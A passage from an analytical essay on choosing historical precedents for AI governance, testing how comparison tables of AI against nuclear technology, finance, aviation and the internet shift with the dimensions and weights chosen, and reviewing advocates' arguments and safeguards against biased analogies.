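A simple version of the test works on the invented table. If the analyst leaves out one dimension at a time and keeps the others equal, finance is never beaten, but it wins alone in only two of the six trials:

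| Dimension left out | Winner | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Biotechnology, internet and finance tie | 5 |
| Chokepoint | Biotechnology, internet and finance tie | 4 |
| Private control | Biotechnology and finance tie | 5 |
| Pace | Finance | 4 |
| Diffusion | Finance | 4 |
| Largest plausible harm | Internet and finance tie | 3 |

There are 63 ways to select one or more of the six dimensions. With equal weights, finance comes first or joint first in 35 of them, biotechnology in 26, the internet in 24, climate in 10, and nuclear technology and aviation in 4 each. The four selections in which nuclear technology comes first or joint first all include harm and leave out private control, pace and diffusion. Someone could therefore make any of the six precedents win by choosing the dimensions deliberately, but far fewer selections would work for nuclear technology than for finance.

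These counts are not probabilities, because they treat all selections of dimensions equally, whether a selection includes all six or only diffusion, which nobody would seriously use alone. They are still more informative than a single winner, because they show that finance does well under many assumptions and that the case for nuclear technology depends on a few.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the winner is a good match. One way to check is to compare each precedent with chance. If every score were picked at random from 0 to 4, a precedent would be 10.6 points from AI on average. Aviation, at 10, is barely closer, and nuclear technology, at 12, is further away. Finance, at 5, is clearly closer than chance, though a perfect match would be 0.

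### Tests of the published AI tables

The two best-known tables comparing AI with earlier technologies have not been tested this way, partly because Allen and Chan's ratings and Vermeer's yes-or-no answers have no numerical weights or totals. This avoids false precision, but readers have to supply the weights themselves, and two readers can pick different winners without realising why.

Vermeer's conditional verdicts do amount to one important test, an informal sensitivity analysis of AI's scores, though not of the rows or their weights.

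Adding weights to his table would change the winner only in mixed cases. If AI matches nuclear technology or encryption on all four rows, no weights can make another precedent a better match. But if barriers are high and no assets are controllable, AI matches nuclear technology on barriers and encryption on assets, so whichever of those two rows has more weight determines the winner.

In the other mixed case, barriers are low but assets are controllable. Nuclear technology then doesn't match AI on barriers, encryption doesn't match on assets, and genetic engineering doesn't match on dual use. As long as risk has at least as much weight as any other row, the winner is the precedent whose mismatch is on the row with the least weight. For example, genetic engineering wins if that row is dual use, and nuclear technology wins if it is barriers.

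Adding rows would be a more demanding test. The summary of Vermeer's report lists characteristics that have no row in the table, including whether people agree about a technology's risks and whether its developers can form a community with shared interests. If an analyst added a row for agreement about the risks and answered "yes" for nuclear technology and "no" for AI, the two would no longer match on every row, and the weights would begin to matter even in the case where they had seemed irrelevant.

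The British guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* suggests a sensible way to report results that change with the weights. In its worked example, one criterion has 50 per cent of the weight, and option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5. When that weight rises to 60 per cent and two others fall by 5 percentage points each, C wins by 83 to 82.5. The guidance says the participants may then need to discuss the trade-off further, and that both options could go forward to the next stage, where officials have to compare costs and benefits or cost-effectiveness.

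The example also shows that a score can matter more than a weight. An earlier table in the same guidance is identical except that it gives option C 40 points on the first criterion instead of 80. With that score, C would lose under both sets of weights, 85 to 68.5 and 82.5 to 75.

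## Whether advocates choose dimensions to suit their conclusion

Advocates who can choose the dimensions freely can make almost any precedent score closest to AI, as the arithmetic of dropping rows shows, but they don't necessarily do this. They may rate the same dimensions and disagree about the scores, a disagreement that better evidence could settle. They may also rate different dimensions because they want a regulator to do different things.

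### Five arguments side by side

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an IAEA-like body for future AI far more capable than people. They argued that such systems might threaten human existence, and that tracking computing power and energy use could make inspection workable. Hassabis also cited the IAEA as an example in a 2025 interview.

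Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways. AI has far more uses. It has no input that suppliers can withhold the way they can withhold plutonium or enriched uranium. Its strategic value also rises gradually with performance, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. They prefer models such as the Food and Drug Administration, the international bodies for aviation and telecommunications, and the law of the sea.

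The next table sets these arguments beside Hassabis's later proposal, Amodei's case for an FAA, and Cruz's case for treating AI like the early internet:

| Advocate | Preferred model | Dimensions in the argument | Missing or played down |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders, 2023 | IAEA | Scale of harm; whether outsiders can track compute and energy | Spread to more developers |
| Horowitz and Kahn, 2025 | FDA, aviation and telecoms bodies, law of the sea | Range of uses; inputs that suppliers can withhold; whether possession alone brings power | Size of the worst harm |
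| Hassabis, 2026 | FINRA | Pace; uncertainty; need for technical expertise; racing | Physical chokepoints |
| Amodei, 2026 | FAA | Economic value; deaths from bad design or operation | Whether anyone can recall a published model |
| Cruz | Early internet | Economic growth | Size of the worst harm |

The Cruz entry covers only his comparison of American and European growth, which does not measure harm. Vermeer treats Mozilla's 2023 statement on openness as an argument for the internet model, but acknowledges that the statement never mentions the internet.

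OpenAI's leaders and Horowitz and Kahn both rate control over AI's inputs, and seem to give it opposite scores. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and expect Chinese firms to match today's chipmakers eventually. But they seem to be rating a slightly different property from OpenAI's leaders. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, so they ask whether suppliers can withhold chips, while OpenAI's leaders ask whether inspectors can see how people use them. Smuggling is strong evidence that suppliers can't withhold chips, but weaker evidence that inspectors can't monitor their use, because a large cluster of smuggled chips still needs a building and a lot of power.

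OpenAI's leaders and Horowitz and Kahn disagree about harm partly because they are rating different kinds of AI. OpenAI's leaders wanted inspections only above a high capability threshold, and thought the risks of 2023's systems were "commensurate with other Internet technologies". Horowitz and Kahn focus on AI short of superintelligence, which they call an ambiguous and unproven concept. They accept that a breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons on their third dimension. A table with separate columns for current AI and superintelligence would show that the two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. They would still disagree about whether superintelligence is likely enough to justify designing an institution for it.

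Axios reported that the three company heads all want outsiders to test the most advanced models and all cite the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons. They disagree over whether the government alone should have the final say. A table of technology traits can't explain that disagreement, because the technology is the same in all three plans.

None of the three models accounts for who would gain from the rules. Axios reports that critics fear certification would entrench the biggest companies, which already have the lawyers and security teams to get through it. Hassabis would exempt AI models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. That partly answers the objection, but a new company trying to reach the frontier would still face the full process.

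### How irrelevant details can change advice

People can also favour a precedent without deciding to. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich reported three experiments on this in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). In the first two, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

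In the third experiment, 42 political science students recommended a response to an invented international crisis. Gilovich planted details that recalled a past war but had no bearing on the decision. In the version that echoed the Second World War, for example, refugees fled in boxcars, and in the one that echoed Vietnam, they fled in small boats. Students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention.

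The groups were small, and the students had nothing at stake. The football results make the finding harder to dismiss as a beginner's mistake, since coaches judge players for a living. All three studies concern accidental influence, so they are not evidence that advocates pick analogies on purpose.

AI debates contain many similar cues. According to AI Frontiers, Hassabis brought up the IAEA after an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer. The question may have prompted the comparison, or he may have planned to make it anyway.

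### Whether analogies guide decisions or justify them

Historians have the same difficulty with real wars. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined the American decisions to escalate in Vietnam. He argues that analogies help leaders define a problem, judge what is at stake, and estimate how well each option would work and how dangerous it would be.

Khong argues that the Korean War shaped American decisions about Vietnam in 1965. President Johnson's advisers recommended gradual bombing and ground troops but rejected heavier attacks on North Vietnam, because they feared that China would intervene as it had in 1950, when American forces in Korea neared its border. The analogy would not need to match these details so closely if officials had cited Korea only to defend a decision they had already made. They also used the analogy in private meetings, where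 they had no public to persuade.

Neither point is conclusive. Fear of China and reluctance to accept defeat might have led to the same policy even if no one had thought of Korea, and officials also try to persuade each other in private.

Two memos from the period show how selectively people can examine analogies, with each official carefully listing differences for the analogy that weakened his own case. In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official who opposed escalation, listed differences between South Vietnam and Korea. In Korea the United States had a UN mandate, a stable government to defend and an open invasion to repel. Ball thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide. In June 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, examined that comparison and concluded that France had been in a much weaker position.

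In *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (1995), Taylor and Rourke tested whether analogies shaped Congress's decisions before the 1991 Gulf War. Supporters of force could cite the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France gave in to Hitler, and opponents could cite Vietnam. The results were evidence against analogies driving policy, and fit better with politicians using them to explain positions they already hold.

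Both findings could be right. Johnson's advisers had to choose among detailed military options, and an analogy could help them guess what China would do. Members of Congress faced a yes-or-no vote that mostly followed party lines. The published arguments about AI are more like the speeches in Congress, because they are meant to persuade. Historians may eventually learn from internal records whether a company compared precedents before choosing its policy, but they can't learn this from its public essays.

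### RAND's rule for choosing rows

Vermeer is unusually open about how he chose the rows of his RAND table. He calls them a subset of the relevant criteria and says each is shared across one or more of his four historical cases. He doesn't seem to have been aiming for a particular winner, since his verdict changes with the kind of AI he assumes. His selection rule still affects the result.

First, the rule excludes very little. A trait qualifies if it appears in at least one of the four technologies, so state ownership, which nuclear technology had, would qualify as easily as dual use. The rule therefore can't explain why the table has these four rows rather than four others.

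Second, taking a table's rows only from the precedents leaves out any trait that is new with AI. For example, Hassabis and Amodei both expect AI to help build better AI, which no reactor or encryption program could do for its successors. A trait like that might be the best reason to think none of the precedents fits. Adding some rows drawn from AI would correct this.

Vermeer's text also contains 18 similarities and differences between AI and the four technologies, but he lists them separately for each technology, so he can count a trait for one and omit it for another. He notes that AI researchers, like genetic engineers, are often the ones who point out the risks of their own work. Nuclear physicists such as Szilard and Bohr did so too, but his nuclear list leaves out that similarity. If the trait had been a row in the table, he would have had to assess it for all four technologies.

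### When a convenient choice is a fair one

Every advocate in the comparison above relies on dimensions that favour their own model. This is weak evidence of bias, because honest advocates would do the same. If Horowitz and Kahn rejected the nuclear model because AI has so many uses, they would write about those uses.

People with different goals also have good reason to use different dimensions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that nuclear models dominate proposals about global catastrophes and international security, while the EU's AI Act borrows from product safety law. A regulator deciding whether a medical device is safe to sell has little need for a row on great-power rivalry. In one essay, Amodei compares AI with aeroplanes when he discusses licensing and with nuclear weapons when he discusses the balance of power between countries. These comparisons don't contradict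 each other because, as Goodman argued, likeness depends on purpose.

A better test is whether advocates keep using a dimension when it hurts their case. None of the three most detailed arguments fully passes it.

OpenAI's leaders argued that nobody could reliably stop superintelligence from being built, because the cost of building it was falling each year and the number of developers was rising rapidly. They did not discuss that, for the same reasons, their inspectorate would have more sites to find every year. They could reply that supervising a project is easier than preventing it, and that only the largest projects would cross the threshold for inspection. But, like any compute limit, that threshold would have to keep falling as costs fell.

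Horowitz and Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, count AI's wide range of uses against the nuclear model, but the bodies they prefer do no better on that dimension. The aviation organisation covers a single industry, and the FDA covers a limited set of products. Horowitz and Kahn justify these models by a different property, that they manage capabilities widely available to states and individuals. They can fairly answer that many specialised bodies would divide AI's uses among them. But someone who wants an IAEA for AI could defend the proposal in the same way, by limiting the agency to the largest training runs.

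Amodei warns that AI will overload drug regulators, because a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European process. Yet he also likens AI to drugs and wants models tested before release, and an AI agency could be overloaded in the same way. His partial answer is that the government could authorise private organisations to do the testing. He also argues for treating the two cases differently because AI's own risks are new and emerge quickly, while AI may make drugs safer and more predictable.

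These gaps show where a sceptical reader should question the three arguments. They don't prove bad faith, and all three arguments could still hold with some repairs.

A second test is whether the preferred model changes when the reasons for it change. Altman has supported something like the IAEA since 2023, but his emphasis has changed. In February 2026 he stressed the ability to respond rapidly to changing circumstances, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By July, SiliconANGLE reported, he was arguing that rival powers had governed dangerous technologies together, and he had added aviation and finance as models. The IAEA is a doubtful model for rapid response, since more than four years passed between the exposure of Iran's secret nuclear programme in August 2002 and the first UN sanctions over it. Altman may simply have found more reasons for the same proposal,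 but the proposal deserves extra scrutiny because it stayed the same while the arguments for it changed.

Hassabis cited the IAEA in 2025, spoke in January 2026 of an international equivalent of CERN, and proposed a body like FINRA in July. He is evidently not attached to one precedent. He may decide first what the institution should do and then look for a familiar example, in which case the likeness between AI and the precedent matters little to his argument.

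Amodei comes closest to saying in advance what would change his mind, since he might want stricter rules than those of an FAA-style regulator if AI came to threaten humanity itself. But he doesn't say how to measure whether AI poses that threat, so he and his critics could still disagree about whether it does.

### Lists of likenesses and differences

The easiest safeguard comes from Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught American officials how to use history and described their methods in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advise decision-makers to first sort their beliefs about the present situation into what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed. Then, whenever an analogy comes up, decision-makers should list how it resembles the present and how it differs.

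May found that policymakers rarely test whether an analogy fits or ask how it might mislead them. Petraeus, later a leading American general, quotes this complaint and adds that people who are convinced history is repeating itself tend to notice only the facts that support that belief.

One of Neustadt and May's cases is the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier died at an army base in New Jersey, American officials recalled the pandemic of 1918, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, but the pandemic never came, and officials halted the programme after some recipients developed a paralysing illness. A list of differences between the two years would have included antibiotics, which doctors in 1918 did not have for the pneumonia that often followed flu.

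For an IAEA for AI, the first step might look like this:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train the leading models in large data centres | How soon smaller or scattered sites will be enough | Dangerous abilities will appear first in the largest training runs |

The presumption in the last column carries much of the argument, and a list of likenesses between AI and uranium would not reveal it.

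The exercise takes about an hour and needs no special skill. Its weakness is that the person who favours an analogy usually writes the lists. Ball and Bundy would have done better to swap memos, so that each listed the differences for the analogy he liked.

### Stronger safeguards and what they cost

A table's maker can publish the dimensions before filling in any scores. This prevents them from adding a row after seeing that their preferred precedent is scoring badly. Publishing first works less well than in a laboratory, because anyone who knows the subject can predict many of the scores. Someone who includes a row for state control, for example, already knows that nuclear technology will score badly on it. Fixing the list also makes it harder to respond to surprises. The best compromise is to allow late additions, mark them as late, and report the result with and without them.

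Coders who don't know which conclusion the sponsor wants can reduce bias in the scores, but they can't correct a biased choice of rows made before they start. Coders who know enough to rate AI's verifiability have probably also read the arguments about an IAEA for AI and can guess the purpose. Removing the technologies' names helps little, because a description that mentions enriched uranium still identifies nuclear technology. A sponsor could have engineers answer narrow questions, such as how much electricity a site uses, but someone else would then have to turn the answers into scores and could introduce bias.

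Opponents can also design the table together, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. Before scoring, each side states which result would change its mind. Horowitz and Kahn could agree with supporters of an IAEA for AI to use separate rows for finding chips and for withholding them, which would remove one source of confusion. The process is slow, and each side may veto the rows that matter most to the other. Choosing the participants is also a problem. The heads of three leading AI companies could probably agree on a table easily, but they would have little reason to include a row for the effect on smaller competitors.

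The most thorough safeguard extends the statisticians' tests of country rankings by reporting the result for every defensible combination of dimensions, weights, dates and rules for combining scores. There are 63 ways to choose one or more of six dimensions. With four dates for each precedent's scores, three rules for combining scores and two definitions of a physical asset, there are 1,512 results, so somebody has to summarise them.

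An advocate can still influence the summary by deciding which tables count as reasonable. With the invented scores used earlier, nuclear technology came first or joint first in 4 of the 63 equally weighted selections. If its supporters insist that every reasonable table must include harm and leave out pace and diffusion as redundant, only eight selections remain, and nuclear technology comes first or joint first in four of those. Both restrictions sound sensible, so the table's maker should publish the excluded results and the reasons for excluding them.

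Most readers of a newspaper article about an "FAA for AI" won't do any of this, but they can write two short lists and check whether the author would accept the same dimensions in a rival's argument. A government about to spend years building an agency has time for the slower methods. It should invite both the people who proposed the new rules and the people the rules would burden to choose the table's rows.
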